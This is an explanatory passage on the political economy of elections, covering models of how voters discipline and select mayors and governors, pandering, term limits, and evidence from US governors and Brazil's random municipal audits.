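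Voters can get effort if they also set a standard for each term and let it depend on the mayor's reputation at the start of that term. Schwabe chooses the standards so that voters expect equally good results from every incumbent and from a newcomer. Suppose a newcomer has a 50% chance of being competent, and that a competent newcomer works hard enough to raise the chance of good roads by 0.4. The voter then expects a gain of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. From a mayor with a reputation of 80%, she needs an effort that adds only 0.25 if he is competent, because $0.8 \times 0.25$ is also 0.2. In general, if $\mu$ is his reputation and $e(\mu)$ is what a competent mayor's effort adds, the standards have to ensure that

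$$\mu \, e(\mu) = \text{a constant}.$$

As a competent mayor's reputation improves, he works less, so voters get no benefit from knowing more about him. But they can punish him, because they expect the same from him as from his challenger and lose nothing by dismissing him when he misses his standard. Schwabe's voters are therefore indifferent between the two, as Ferejohn's are, even though Schwabe does not assume that politicians are identical.

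In other models, voters can punish a well-regarded mayor because of what both sides expect if they don't. If he stayed in office after a failure, he would expect to lose the next election whatever he did, so he would make no effort. Voters therefore have good reason to remove him. Schwabe doubts that these expectations would last if the two sides could talk. The mayor could ask voters to forget the failure and hold him to the old standard, and both sides would gain if they agreed. Schwabe illustrates this with Marion Barry, who became mayor of Washington again in 1995, after a drug conviction in 1990. Voters may have believed that a capable politician would perform as well as before if they treated him as before, though Schwabe does not claim that this explains the election.

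He therefore considers a threat credible if voters and the incumbent could not both do better by returning to another way of dealing with each other that they already use. Game theorists call an equilibrium that passes this test weakly renegotiation-proof. Schwabe's reputation-dependent standards pass it because voters do equally well with every incumbent, so no mayor can offer them a better deal than they would get from a newcomer.

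Anesi and Buisseret (2022), in *Making Elections Work*, are more optimistic about what voters can achieve without binding themselves. The University of Luxembourg's *Making Elections Work with Prof. Vincent Anesi* (2021) explains in plain language the difficulties they consider. Politicians know more than voters, and voters can only keep or replace an incumbent and cannot commit to that choice until they are in the voting booth. Anesi and Buisseret find conditions under which voters in repeated elections can still come as close as they like to the best possible result, even when politicians' effort and types are both hidden. Like other results about repeated elections, theirs concerns what voters could achieve in some equilibrium, and the same election may have other equilibria that are worse for them.

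### Where the commitment problem remains

Fearon's argument is strongest when everybody knows that the next term is the incumbent's last and that good types will still do better in it than bad ones. In that case, a voter who looks ahead has no reason to keep a worse candidate or dismiss a better one, whatever she said beforehand. The threat of dismissal may still make the incumbent work hard, but how hard depends on how much voters can learn about him from his results and on who is running against him. A town cannot get more effort from its mayor by resolving to be stricter, so it would have to change something else, for instance by finding better challengers or making the office worth more.

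If no term is known to be the last, voters may be able to keep enforcing stricter standards, but only if they and the politicians share the right expectations about future terms. Fearon's model does not rule this out, because it ends after two terms.

The argument also assumes that voters care only about how well the next officeholder will perform. Some may want a thief out of office because he deserves it, even if his successor will be less able. These voters do not face a commitment problem, since they will still want to dismiss him on election day. If a mayor believes enough voters think this way to deprive him of his majority, he has reason to behave even when his challenger is plainly worse.

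## How bad incumbents win re-election by imitating good ones

In Fearon's model, voters keep an incumbent if his record makes him look better than the challenger. A bad incumbent who understands this can behave well for a term, win re-election and then do as he likes, as 30 bad mayors did in the first example of the hundred towns. Each of those towns got one good term but missed its chance to replace a bad mayor.

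In the 1990s, Banks and Sundaram studied elections in which voters cannot directly observe either what politicians do in office or what type they are. Besley and Smart (2007), in *Fiscal restraints and voter welfare*, used a two-term model with both problems to examine which restrictions on government help voters. Besley's book *Principled Agents* brought this literature together.

### When a bad mayor behaves

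In a simple version of the model, from *Paying Politicians*, Besley assumes that good politicians want what voters want, while bad ones can gain by doing something else, such as taking money from a contractor. This gain, $r$, varies from term to term. Office is worth $E$ per term in salary and prestige. A politician can serve at most two terms, and voters see whether he has served them well before they vote.

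In his second term, a bad mayor takes any bribe that comes his way. In his first, he can take the bribe and lose the election, or refuse it and get a second term. That term is worth $E$ plus the average bribe $\mu$, multiplied by his discount factor $\beta$. So he behaves if

$$r \le \beta(E + \mu).$$

If bribes are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no salary, a bad incumbent refuses bribes below 0.45, so he behaves 45% of the time. A salary worth 0.5 raises this to 90%, and with a salary above 0.61 he always behaves.

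Making office worth more also makes bad mayors harder to recognise, as in the hundred towns. Besley adds that pay can change who runs for office.

### A good first term and a worse second one

Let $\pi$ now be the share of good types, and $\lambda$ the probability that a bad mayor behaves in his first term. Voters get good government in that term from all the good mayors and from the bad ones who behave, a share of

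$$\pi + (1-\pi)\lambda.$$

They re-elect all of these and dismiss the other $(1-\pi)(1-\lambda)$. Newcomers are good with probability $\pi$, and bad mayors who won re-election by behaving now stop. The share of towns with good government in the second term is therefore

$$\pi + (1-\pi)(1-\lambda)\pi.$$

With 40% good types, this gives the following results.

| Chance that a bad mayor behaves | Good government in term one | Good government in term two |
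|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

In the top row, good and bad mayors behave differently, so voters can tell them apart. Game theorists call this separation. The bottom row shows pooling, in which bad mayors act like good ones and voters can't distinguish them. Every town then has good government in the first term, but the election doesn't improve government in the second.

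When one more bad mayor imitates a good one, his town is certain to gain a good first term. But he then wins re-election and governs badly, whereas a newcomer would have governed well with probability $\pi$. If the second term matters $w$ times as much as the first, imitation helps voters as long as $w\pi < 1$. With 40% good types, it harms them only if the second term matters more than $1/\pi = 2.5$ times as much. This threshold is calculated from the model, and nobody has measured one in real elections.

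If the two terms matter equally, voters should welcome imitation. The second term might matter more if it were much longer or if the town were due to spend far more money in it. Whether voters should welcome imitation also depends on how good it is.

### Stealing in a cheap year

In Besley and Smart's model, bad politicians steal a little while passing as good. For example, suppose asphalt is cheap in some years and expensive in others, and only the mayor knows which. A good mayor lays more road in a cheap year. Voters see how much road they got and what they paid for it. In a cheap year, a bad mayor can therefore lay only as much road as a good mayor would in an expensive year, charge the expensive-year price and keep the difference.

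Suppose a good mayor lays 10 kilometres of road in an expensive year, when each kilometre costs 1.5 million, for a total of 15 million. In a cheap year, when a kilometre costs 1 million, a bad mayor can imitate him by charging the town the same 15 million for the same 10 kilometres and keeping 5 million. If he gave up on re-election, he could steal 20 million, the most the town can raise, and he will steal that much in his second term if he gets one. With a discount factor of 0.9, imitation is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 20 = 23$ million to him, so he imitates. With a factor of 0.7, it is worth only 19 million, so he steals the 20 million now.

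How many bad mayors can imitate good ones depends on how common expensive years are. If half of all years are expensive, every bad mayor in a cheap year can pass as a good one. If only one year in three is expensive and every bad mayor in a cheap year imitated good ones, bad mayors would present expensive-year budgets twice as often as good mayors, and voters would dismiss anyone who presented one. According to the formulas in *Political Agency and Public Finance*, a set of lecture slides on the model, half of the bad mayors in cheap years imitate good ones in the one-in-three case. With a discount factor of 0.9, voters re-elect five out of six mayors who present an expensive-year budget.

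A bad mayor who imitates a good one gives voters only what a good mayor would give them in a high-cost year. Suppose this is worth 10 million more to the town than outright theft, and an average term under a good mayor is worth 15 million more than theft. If $\pi$ is the share of politicians who are good and the second term counts for 0.9 times as much as the first, imitation gains the town 10 million in the first term and loses it $0.9 \times \pi \times 15$ million in the second. Imitation therefore does net harm if more than 74% of politicians are good.

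Reforms that make imitation harder can therefore backfire. If voters have more than a one-in-six chance of learning the true price of asphalt before the election, imitation is no longer worth 20 million, and bad mayors steal everything in their first term. Voters can then dismiss them all, but this makes up for the extra theft only if the replacements are likely enough to be good. Comparing a mayor with neighbouring mayors has the same drawback, because where most politicians are bad, voters mostly replace one bad mayor with another. A cap on the town's budget makes imitation more attractive to a bad mayor by reducing what he can steal outright, which helps voters when good politicians are rare.

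Having a few good politicians can even leave voters worse off than having none. If all politicians were equally bad, voters could let the mayor with a discount factor of 0.7 steal 6 million in his first term and still re-elect him, since any replacement would be just as bad. He would be willing to stop at 6 million because he would get $6 + 0.7 \times 20 = 20$ million, as much as from stealing everything in his first term. Once a few politicians are good, stealing 6 million reveals that he is bad, because an imitator can hide only 5 million. Voters would then rather try a newcomer, so they can no longer credibly promise to re-elect him, and he steals the full 20 million.

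### Good mayors who do the popular thing

The discussion so far has assumed that good incumbents serve voters without considering re-election. They may find this harder if voters cannot recognise good work. Suppose that each term a town needs either its roads resurfaced or a drain replaced, and only the mayor knows which. Voters believe resurfacing is right seven times out of ten, and they know that some mayors favour drain work because a relative would get the job. A good mayor who replaces a drain that is about to fail will look like one of those mayors. If he wants another term badly enough, he resurfaces the roads instead. Economists call it pandering when a politician chooses what looks good to voters over what he knows is better for them.

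Voters get better government during a bad mayor's first term if he imitates good mayors, but they get worse government if a good mayor panders. If every mayor resurfaces the roads, voters also can't use the resurfacing to tell good mayors from bad ones.

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) examines who should make such decisions. In the model, officials want to leave a legacy and to stay in office. If voters cannot learn before the election whether a decision was right, and officials care enough about office, every official does what is popular. In the example, the decision is then right seven times out of ten, the same as in a referendum. Voters might do better with an official they cannot remove, such as an appointed judge. If officials care less about office, they follow their own convictions, and the election weeds out some of those whose aims differ from the voters',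 so an elected official is better than a judge.

Pandering also becomes less of a problem if voters are likely to find out before the election whether a decision was right. In Maskin and Tirole's model, if the chance of this is high enough, all officials make the right decision. If the chance is moderate, some bad officials do the popular thing, which is usually better than what they would rather do, and all other officials follow their convictions.

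An official can also pander to look competent. In an earlier model by Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001), which Maskin and Tirole contrast with their own, incumbents want voters to think they are well informed. Bonfiglioli and Gancia find that incumbents neglect costly policies whose benefits come later, because better results today make them look more competent. They also find that uncertainty reduces this short-sightedness, because when results depend more on luck, voters learn less from them and incumbents gain less by sacrificing later results to improve current ones.

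Some evidence on judges fits the theory. Maskin and Tirole cite Besley and Payne, who found that workers file more employment-discrimination charges in American states where judges face re-election. Besley and Payne attribute the difference to judges' incentives rather than to the kind of person who becomes a judge. Their finding suggests that elections change what judges do, but does not show whether elected or appointed judges decide more cases correctly.

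### Why a term limit can help

Pandering gives voters a reason to want term limits, which only weaken voters' control in Barro's and Ferejohn's models. *Term limits and electoral accountability* (Smart and Sturm, 2013) works out this argument for elections that continue indefinitely. Its model applies to the town with the drain. A mayor gains 1 in any term he does what he prefers. Good mayors prefer whatever the town needs, which is resurfacing 70% of the time. Bad mayors want the drain whenever the town needs it and often when it does not, so they prefer resurfacing only 30% of the time.

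Without a term limit, and with a discount factor of 0.95, even a bad mayor who always resurfaces can expect future terms worth 5.7 to him today, compared with the 1 he would gain by replacing the drain now. So every mayor resurfaces, and voters dismiss anyone who does not. Smart and Sturm call this the timid equilibrium. They prove that when politicians are patient enough, voters cannot do better in any equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the incumbent's current reputation and what is needed at the time.

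A two-term limit reduces the value of re-election to a first-term mayor to at most 0.95. Because this is less than 1, he does what he prefers in both terms. Good mayors then always make the right decision, and bad ones make it 60% of the time. If 40% of politicians are good, first-term mayors make the right decision 76% of the time. Voters re-elect the mayors who resurface, which 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones do. As a result, 61% of second-term mayors are good, and second-term mayors make the right decision 84% of the time. Across both terms, mayors make the right decision about 79% of the time instead of 70%.

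In this example, the term limit helps only if more than about 20% of politicians are good. If 10% were good, it would reduce correct decisions to 65%, because most mayors who followed their own preferences would have bad ones.

Voters could in principle get the same result by promising to re-elect mayors less often, but Smart and Sturm point out that this promise would not be credible. A constitutional term limit solves this problem because it binds voters in advance. This need for commitment is an alternative to Fearon's explanation for the popularity of term limits.

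A three-term limit would not work with mayors this patient. The second and third terms together would be worth up to 1.85, so first-term mayors would be timid again. With a discount factor below about 0.62, first-term mayors would not be timid, and voters would benefit from being able to keep a promising mayor for a third term. If politicians are impatient enough to follow their preferences even without a limit, any limit only deprives voters of good mayors.

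These results depend on what mayors get from office. Suppose a salary or prestige adds 0.06 to the value of each term. A second term is then worth $0.95 \times 1.06 = 1.007$ today, slightly more than the mayor gains by doing what he prefers now. All first-term mayors then choose resurfacing, regardless of what the town needs, and all win re-election. Voters get the right decision only 73% of the time. A one-term limit would raise this to 76%, because no mayor would have a reason to pander.

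Term limits may also discourage good candidates. In the example, the two-term limit cuts the value of a political career by 88% for a good politician and by 79% for a bad one. Smart and Sturm warn that the average quality of candidates could fall if both types have similar alternatives outside politics. They assume that voters rarely learn what the town needed. If voters always knew, they could dismiss any mayor who made the wrong decision, and patient mayors would always make the right one even without a term limit.

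### When office is worth too much

The model in *Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy* (Duggan and Martinelli, 2019) has many types of politician, a continuous range of policies, and results that depend partly on luck. In this model, a below-average politician may hesitate between "taking it easy" (staying close to the policy he likes) and "going for broke" (imitating the better types).

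As office becomes more valuable, voters demand better results, but above-average politicians still meet the standard almost every time. Under some further assumptions, even the worst type ends up making an all-out effort to win re-election. Nearly all incumbents then win, whatever their type. The election works as a sanction, because it makes all politicians aim higher, but it no longer selects the good ones.

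Voters benefit from an incumbent's efforts to look good when more is always better, as with road quality. But they can get too much of a policy such as economic stimulus. A politician may overheat the economy to show that he would manage it well next term, and voters reward him for it even though it hurts them. They understand what he is doing, but a politician who can overheat the economy is more likely to be one of the better ones, and voters cannot commit to ignoring that evidence.

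Kartik and Van Weelden (2018), in *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, find that selection also disappears under a two-term limit when politicians care enough about office, because all first-term officeholders behave alike. Voters then choose between an incumbent who no longer needs to impress them and a newcomer who does. They favour the newcomer if wanting re-election makes politicians work harder, but if it makes politicians pander, they may prefer the incumbent, even one they know has different aims from theirs.

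Incumbents should therefore do worse where elections mainly restrain corruption and better where they mainly encourage pandering. Kartik and Van Weelden point out that incumbents have an electoral advantage in the United States, Canada and Western Europe, while several studies find a disadvantage in India, Brazil, Zambia and Eastern Europe. This pattern fits the prediction, but seniority, fundraising and party switching also differ between countries. Kartik and Van Weelden also mention one researcher who used another method and found neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in Brazil and India.

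### Whether voters eventually find a good mayor

Kartik and colleagues model elections that repeat forever without term limits, and ask where they lead. Some politicians are good types, who always put in effort. The others, whom they call opportunists, like holding office but dislike effort. Each term produces a result that partly reflects the incumbent's effort, such as whether a mayor's town passes an inspection. Voters then choose the candidate more likely to put in effort next term, and an incumbent who loses never returns. Voters look only one term ahead, as they might if there were too many of them to coordinate on a longer plan.

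Whether voters can get opportunists to work in every term depends on how patient they are, how much they dislike effort and how accurate the inspections are. If $\delta$ is an opportunist's discount factor, $\kappa$ the cost of effort as a share of the value of a term, and $a$ the probability that an inspection correctly reflects his effort, full discipline is possible if

$$\delta \ge \frac{\kappa}{a - (1-a)(1-\kappa)}.$$

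If the effort of working offsets half the value of a term and inspections are right 80% of the time, the threshold for mayors' discount factor is 0.71. At a discount factor of 0.9, there is therefore an equilibrium in which all mayors always work. Voters expect a newcomer to work too, so, like Ferejohn's voters, they are indifferent between keeping a mayor and electing a new one. They can therefore dismiss mayors who fail an inspection.

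But the same town can also settle into a worse equilibrium. Suppose 40% of politicians are good and new opportunists work half the time. Once a mayor has passed an inspection, he works in every term, and voters keep him until he next fails. A mayor who has only failed so far has a 56% chance of losing his job after each failure. Good mayors fail one inspection in five, so voters eventually dismiss them too. New opportunists keep taking office, and by Kartik and colleagues' formulas, mayors continue indefinitely to be idle in about 7% of terms.

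In this town, a mayor who passes once and then fails is a good type with probability 52%, compared with 40% for a newcomer. Voters still dismiss him, because they expect an opportunist with his record to stop working if they keep him. That leaves a 52% chance that he would work next term, compared with 70% for a newcomer. Kartik and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium where idleness never ends, voters dismiss some incumbents who have better reputations than newcomers. The equilibrium they construct also relies on only loosely restricting what voters may believe if a mayor they should have dismissed stays on, so it may be less robust than the good equilibrium.

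The outcome is different where full discipline is impossible. Suppose inspections are right only 60% of the time and the burden of effort equals 90% of the value of a term. No discount factor is then high enough for full discipline, and there is an equilibrium in which opportunists with a discount factor of 0.9 never work. Voters keep a mayor as long as he has passed at least as many inspections as he has failed. An opportunist passes only 40% of the time, so his failures eventually outnumber his passes. A good mayor passes 60% of the time and has a one-in-three chance that this never happens to him. Voters replace mayors until they find a good one whose failures never outnumber his passes, and he stays in office permanently.

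Kartik and colleagues prove that when full discipline is impossible, every equilibrium ends with a good type in office permanently. An opportunist cannot stay forever, because either voters would become convinced of his type and expect him to be idle, or he would have to keep working like a good type. Only a continuing risk of dismissal could make him do that, and under such a risk he is eventually dismissed. A good mayor can last because some newcomers are always idle, so voters prefer an incumbent with a good enough reputation to any newcomer. Some good mayors reach that level and never fall below it. Since each replacement has some chance of being such a mayor, voters eventually find one.

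In the example, only 13% of newcomers are good mayors who will never fall behind. Voters go through an average of six or seven others before they elect one, and each of those others serves about five terms. With four-year terms, that takes about 130 years.

Real mayors retire or die long before that. Kartik and colleagues acknowledge that if incumbents also leave for such reasons, good government cannot be permanent where full discipline is impossible. Good types still hold office almost all the time if these departures are rare enough, but a two-term limit would remove even the best mayor after his second term.

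The result also depends on how voters choose. Kartik and colleagues cannot say whether a single voter who looks far ahead would always end up with a good type. They also assume that voters lose little by replacing a mayor and that newcomers come from the same pool as incumbents. If voters would lose a lot by replacing a mayor, they may keep an idle one, as voters did in the hundred towns because challengers were weak.

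Finally, some politicians must be good types, who work whether or not it helps them win and who do not pander. If a good type sometimes fails to work, voters still find him, but they get less from him. If all politicians are opportunists, there is always an equilibrium in which none of them works, however often voters replace them.

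## American governors under term limits

Researchers cannot determine from theory alone how much sanctioning and selection each contribute to better government. To measure how the threat of dismissal affects officeholders, they need to compare those who face an election with similar ones who do not. American term limits make this possible, because a governor in his last permitted term has the same powers as one who can run again but cannot seek re-election. Economists call this a natural experiment, because a law rather than a researcher separates the two groups. *Term Limits*, a review of the research by Fowler (2024), counts 36 states that limit their governors' terms.

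### Higher taxes in the last term

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, used this idea to study governors from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending per person were higher under governors who could not run again, but only if the governor was a Democrat. They describe a fiscal cycle in states with term limits, which lowers state income when the governor cannot run again. In a 1993 draft, they also wrote that the Democratic party seemed to lose votes after such a governor's last term. Ferejohn had suggested that parties would find ways to discipline members who were about to retire, but the Democratic party apparently had not done so with these governors.

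Fowler has two objections to this test. First, people disagree about whether higher taxes and spending are bad. Only Democrats raised them, so these governors may have been following their convictions rather than neglecting their work. Second, a governor in his last term has usually won re-election, so he may be better than average. Comparing him with a first-term governor then mixes the effect of no longer facing re-election with the effect of being a better governor.

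Besley and Case repeated their analysis in 2003 with data through the mid-1990s. According to *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011), Besley and Case found that the effect of term limits had gradually disappeared and suspected that they had left out a variable.

### Four kinds of governor

Alt and colleagues argue that the missing variable is the length of the limit. More than half of the term-limited governors in the 1995 study could serve only one term, so voters never got to decide whether to re-elect them. Between 1965 and 1992, 14 states replaced a one-term limit with a two-term limit. From then on, governors in those states who could not run again had already been re-elected.

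This change makes it possible to separate the two effects of elections. Governors in the same term have won the same number of elections, so if those who can run again perform better, the reason should be the incentive to win re-election. Governors who cannot run again all lack that incentive, so better performance by those in their second term than by those in their first should reflect greater competence.

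Alt and colleagues use a model to check this reasoning. In the model, incompetent governors never succeed. Competent ones always succeed if they work hard, and sometimes even if they do not. Suppose that half of all newcomers are competent, that a competent governor who does not work hard succeeds 60% of the time, and that every competent governor who can run again works hard. Voters re-elect only governors who succeed, so all second-term governors are competent. (In the model, governors can also lose their competence, which this example leaves out.) The chances of success are then as follows.

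| | Can run again | Cannot run again |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 50% | 30% |
| Second term | 100% | 60% |

Among first-term governors, the chance to run again raises the success rate from 30% to 50%. Among governors who cannot run again, having been reelected raises it from 30% to 60%. The chance to run again has a larger effect in the second term, raising the success rate from 60% to 100%, because only competent governors can turn effort into results. The size of this incentive effect therefore depends on how well voters have screened the governors.

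### What happened when states allowed a second term

Alt and colleagues applied this method to the 14 states, using data from 1950 to 2000. They compared each state with itself over time. They controlled for changes that affected all the states in a given year, for a separate trend in each state, and for differences in income, population, party control and the governor's earlier political experience.

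Besides taxes and spending, they looked at economic growth and borrowing costs. They measured borrowing costs by the interest rate on a state's bonds relative to New Jersey's. Higher borrowing costs can reflect debt or mismanagement, and they use up budget money without giving the public anything. The table compares first-term governors who could not run again with two other groups. Borrowing costs are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

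| | First term, could run again | Second term, could not run again |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | 4.8% lower | 4.1% lower |
| Taxes per person | 3.9% lower | 3.0% lower |
| Borrowing costs | 5.8 points lower | 6.8 points lower |
| Yearly economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher |

The first column shows the estimated effect of incentives, and the second shows the estimated effect of competence. All the estimates except the 0.45 for growth are statistically significant. The growth estimate in the first column is about a quarter of these states' average growth rate. For each outcome, the two effects are close enough in size that Alt and colleagues cannot rule out that they are equal.

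These estimates can explain why the effect that Besley and Case found had faded. Under one-term limits, governors who could not run again spent 4.8% more than first-term governors who could. Under two-term limits, they spent only 0.7% more, because voters had removed some of the worse governors and the remaining ones had more experience. Besley and Case had treated all governors who could not run again as one group. As states changed their limits, second-term governors made up more of that group. The average effect of being unable to run therefore shrank towards zero, though both effects of elections could have been as strong as before.

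### Other things that may have changed

The way the laws changed weakens Alt and colleagues' estimates. Before a state allowed a second term, all its governors were first-term governors who could not run again, and afterwards none were. Both columns of the table therefore compare a state's governors after the reform with those before it. If something else improved the state's government at about the same time, both columns would include that improvement, and the two effects would look similar in size. Allowing for national changes and steady trends reduces this problem but would not remove the effect of a sudden improvement at that time.

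States also choose their term limits, sometimes with a particular governor in mind. Voters may have allowed a second term to keep an unusually good governor, who would then be counted among those who could run again. Alt and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the governors who were in office when the limit changed. The tax estimates stayed almost the same, while the spending estimates rose to 6.5% and 5.0%, and the borrowing cost estimates rose to about 14 basis points in both columns.

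Many of the 14 states are in the South, where incomes and party competition were rising over the same decades. Alt and colleagues found similar effects in Southern and other states, except for the competence effect on borrowing costs. A longer possible career might also have attracted better candidates, which would make the competence effect look too large. After the reforms, governors entered office with an average of just under two more years of political experience, but the increase was not statistically significant.

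A second comparison uses only states that kept the same rule throughout, either a two-term limit or no limit, so it avoids the problem of reforms. In states without limits, taxes per person were 4.5% lower in governors' second terms than in their first. In states with a two-term limit, where second-term governors could not run again, the estimates imply that taxes were only 1.3% lower. The difference of 3.2 percentage points estimates the effect of incentives, although it is significant only at the 10% level. For borrowing costs, the effect of incentives is about 12 basis points and much clearer. The estimates for spending and growth have the expected sign but are too imprecise to show an effect.

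This comparison is good evidence that removing the threat of being voted out affects at least some outcomes. It is weaker evidence that incentives and competence matter equally, because it does not separate their effects as cleanly.

### Screening or experience

Even if second-term governors are more competent, they may have learned the job in their first four years rather than been selected by voters for their ability. Alt and colleagues cannot separate these two explanations, because only governors who have won re-election have that much experience.

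Alt and colleagues compare first-term governors who later won re-election with those who lost or did not run. Neither group had served a term before, so experience should not explain a difference between them. Under the governors who did not win, taxes were about 2.5% higher and yearly growth was 0.7 percentage points lower. This does not show that the winners were more able, because they may have worked harder, or voters may have rewarded them for growth they did not cause. Alt and colleagues suggest studying governors who unexpectedly become able to run again, for example when a court strikes down a term limit. These governors would have passed no additional screening, and they would not have worked for a re-election they thought impossible.

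Comparing the same person with and without an election ahead also controls for lasting differences in ability. Fowler describes a study by Fouirnaies and Hall that compares state legislators this way. Once they could not run again, legislators sponsored fewer bills, did less in committees and missed more votes. They were more experienced by then, which should have helped them do more, so the decline is hard to explain without weaker incentives.

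*How Elections Matter* (List and Sturm, 2004) studies environmental policy, which it treats as a secondary issue. If few voters choose a governor mainly for his environmental policy, elections will do little to screen governors on it. Any difference in environmental policy between governors who can run again and those who cannot is then more likely to come from incentives. List and Sturm do find a difference, as Aruoba and colleagues report.

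Governors' career plans also affect these comparisons. A governor who cannot run again may still want a good record because he hopes to become a senator. A governor who can run again but plans to retire has little to fear from voters. Both cases make the two groups' incentives more alike, so studies that compare the groups may underestimate how much governors' behavior would change if they had no career ahead of them.

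### Estimating how many governors respond

Aruoba and colleagues use a different method, structural estimation. They write down a full model of how governors and voters behave and find the parameter values that best fit the data, which lets them predict what would happen under other rules. They study 93 governors with two-term limits from 32 states, nearly all of whom served between 1978 and 2014. They measure performance by the share of survey respondents with an opinion who rated the governor excellent or good.

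Bad governors in the model differ in how burdensome they find hard work. The burden $c$, as a share of the value of a term in office, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If $\rho_H$ is a governor's chance of re-election when he works hard and $\rho_L$ his chance when he does not, a bad governor works hard in his first term if

$$c < \rho_H - \rho_L.$$

Aruoba and colleagues estimate that 52% of governors are good types, who always work hard. They also estimate that hard work raises a governor's average approval from 43% to 64% and his chance of re-election from 45% to 72%. Given this 27-point gain, a bad governor works hard if the burden is less than 27% of the value of a term, which they estimate is true of 27% of bad governors.

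Governors with high approval in their first term also tend to have high approval in their second, which is evidence that there are two types of governor. The model would not predict this pattern if all governors were alike. The evidence that elections change behaviour comes mainly from a few re-elected governors whose approval fell sharply in their second term, as one would expect if they had worked hard only to win re-election.

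The table shows the share of governors who work hard under different assumptions, and voters' long-run welfare, which Aruoba and colleagues measure by governors' average performance.

| | First term | Second term | Welfare compared with a one-term limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-term limit | 52% | – | – |
| Two-term limit, as estimated | 65% | 60% | 4.2% higher |
| Two-term limit, no bad governor works hard | 52% | 63% | 1.7% higher |
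| Two-term limit, every bad governor works hard in the first term | 100% | 52% | 11.2% higher |

Compared with a one-term limit, the threat of dismissal raises the share of governors who work hard in their first term by 13 percentage points. Selection raises the share who work hard in their second term by 8 points. If no bad governors imitated good ones, selection would raise that share by 11 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of the threat. These results therefore do not clearly contradict Alt and colleagues' finding that the two effects are similar.

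The last row of the table implies that voters should welcome imitation. But most bad governors do not work hard even in their first term, partly because re-election depends on much more than performance. By these estimates, a governor with very low approval still has about a 30% chance of winning, and one with very high approval about a 20% chance of losing. Even if voters could see exactly how hard governors worked, only 42% of bad governors would work hard in their first term, and welfare would rise by just 0.5% because elections would do very little to select good governors. If influences unrelated to performance also stopped varying from election to election, every bad governor would work hard in his first term, and welfare would be 4.8% higher than it is now.

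Comparing average approval between terms can miss both effects. The model predicts an average of 56.7% in governors' first terms and 55.6% in their second. These are close because the threat of losing reelection makes some bad governors work in their first term, while more of the governors in a second term are good. A researcher who compared only the averages might conclude that elections hardly matter. Aruoba and colleagues find no significant difference in average approval between the terms in the survey data.

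### How well the estimates fit

These estimates fit some of the data less well. The model predicts that re-elected governors lose an average of 4.6 points of approval in their second term, but they actually lost only 2.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Governors' approval might also be similar in both terms because voters in some states are more generous to all their governors, rather than because governors differ in type.

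Aruoba and colleagues also checked the model against 30 governors who could serve only one term. The model predicts an average approval of 54.0% for these governors, and the actual figure was 55.3%. The researchers regard this as support for the model, but first-term governors who could run again also averaged 55.3%, so the direct comparison shows no effect of incentives. With so few governors, the comparison could easily miss the 2.7-point effect the model predicts.

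The results also depend on using approval as the measure of performance. When Aruoba and colleagues use state unemployment instead, the benefit of a two-term limit over a one-term limit falls from 4.2% to 1.5%. With income growth, the benefit is 1.6%, and the estimated share of bad governors who respond to the threat falls to 9%, which is not clearly different from zero. They prefer approval because it covers more of what governors do and predicts re-election better. But approval also reflects things a governor did not cause and policies he chose because they were popular. The evidence that a second term helps voters is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

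Hu and Xin (2019) also find that incentives matter. Using a method they developed for estimating choices that researchers cannot observe, they estimate that governors become more likely to shirk as the end of their terms approaches.

### Ideology and the case for longer careers

Sieg and Yoon (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Electoral Competition to Evaluate Term Limits*, estimate a model that leaves out effort and in which governors differ in ability and ideology. Voters learn a governor's ability during his first term and then weigh it against his views. To win re-election, some governors choose more moderate fiscal policies than they would like, then follow their own views once they can no longer run. A Democrat who wanted higher taxes than voters did might therefore wait until his last term to raise them, which would fit what Besley and Case found.

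In this model, elections discipline governors by making them more moderate, and select good ones by letting voters keep those who are able. A two-term limit weakens both effects, because governors have no reason to be moderate in their second term and voters can't keep even the ablest after it. According to Aruoba and colleagues' summary of the results, such a limit generally leaves voters worse off than unlimited re-election, by up to 6%. Voters benefit from the limit only if they tire so much of long-serving politicians that they gain more from the change than they lose.

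This figure cannot simply be added to the 4.2% that voters gain when a two-term limit replaces a one-term limit, because the two models use different measures of welfare and different definitions of a good governor. Aruoba and colleagues do not extend their estimates beyond two terms. They point out that longer careers might attract different candidates and change how much luck matters in elections, and they cannot estimate these effects from their data. Fowler also finds little direct evidence on how term limits affect who runs for office.

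## Brazil's random audits of mayors

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began sending auditors to towns chosen by lottery and publishing what they found. The audits measure how well mayors behave more directly than approval ratings and taxes do for governors. Researchers have used the reports to study how voters react to news of theft, and whether mayors steal less when they fear losing an election or being taken to court.

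### A lottery for auditors

Brazilian municipalities spend large federal grants on schools, clinics and roads, with little federal supervision. In May 2003, the government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva began to check this spending through a new agency, the Office of the Comptroller-General (CGU). The CGU chose which municipalities to audit by public draw, held alongside the national lottery, and invited the press and political parties to watch. It picked 26 municipalities in the first draw, one in each state, and 50 or 60 in later ones. Only the largest cities were exempt. By February 2015, the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 of the country's roughly 5,500 municipalities.

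In each town, 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two checking accounts, inspecting building works and listening to residents' complaints. The CGU sent their report to prosecutors, the federal audit court and the town's legislators, and gave a summary to the media. In São Francisco do Conde, in Bahia, auditors found that the town had paid 5 million reais for nine kilometres of road that should have cost about 1 million (Ferraz and Finan, *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, 2008). The contractor, which had no experience of construction, had paid another firm 1.8 million to do the work and had given the mayor and his family an apartment worth 600,000.

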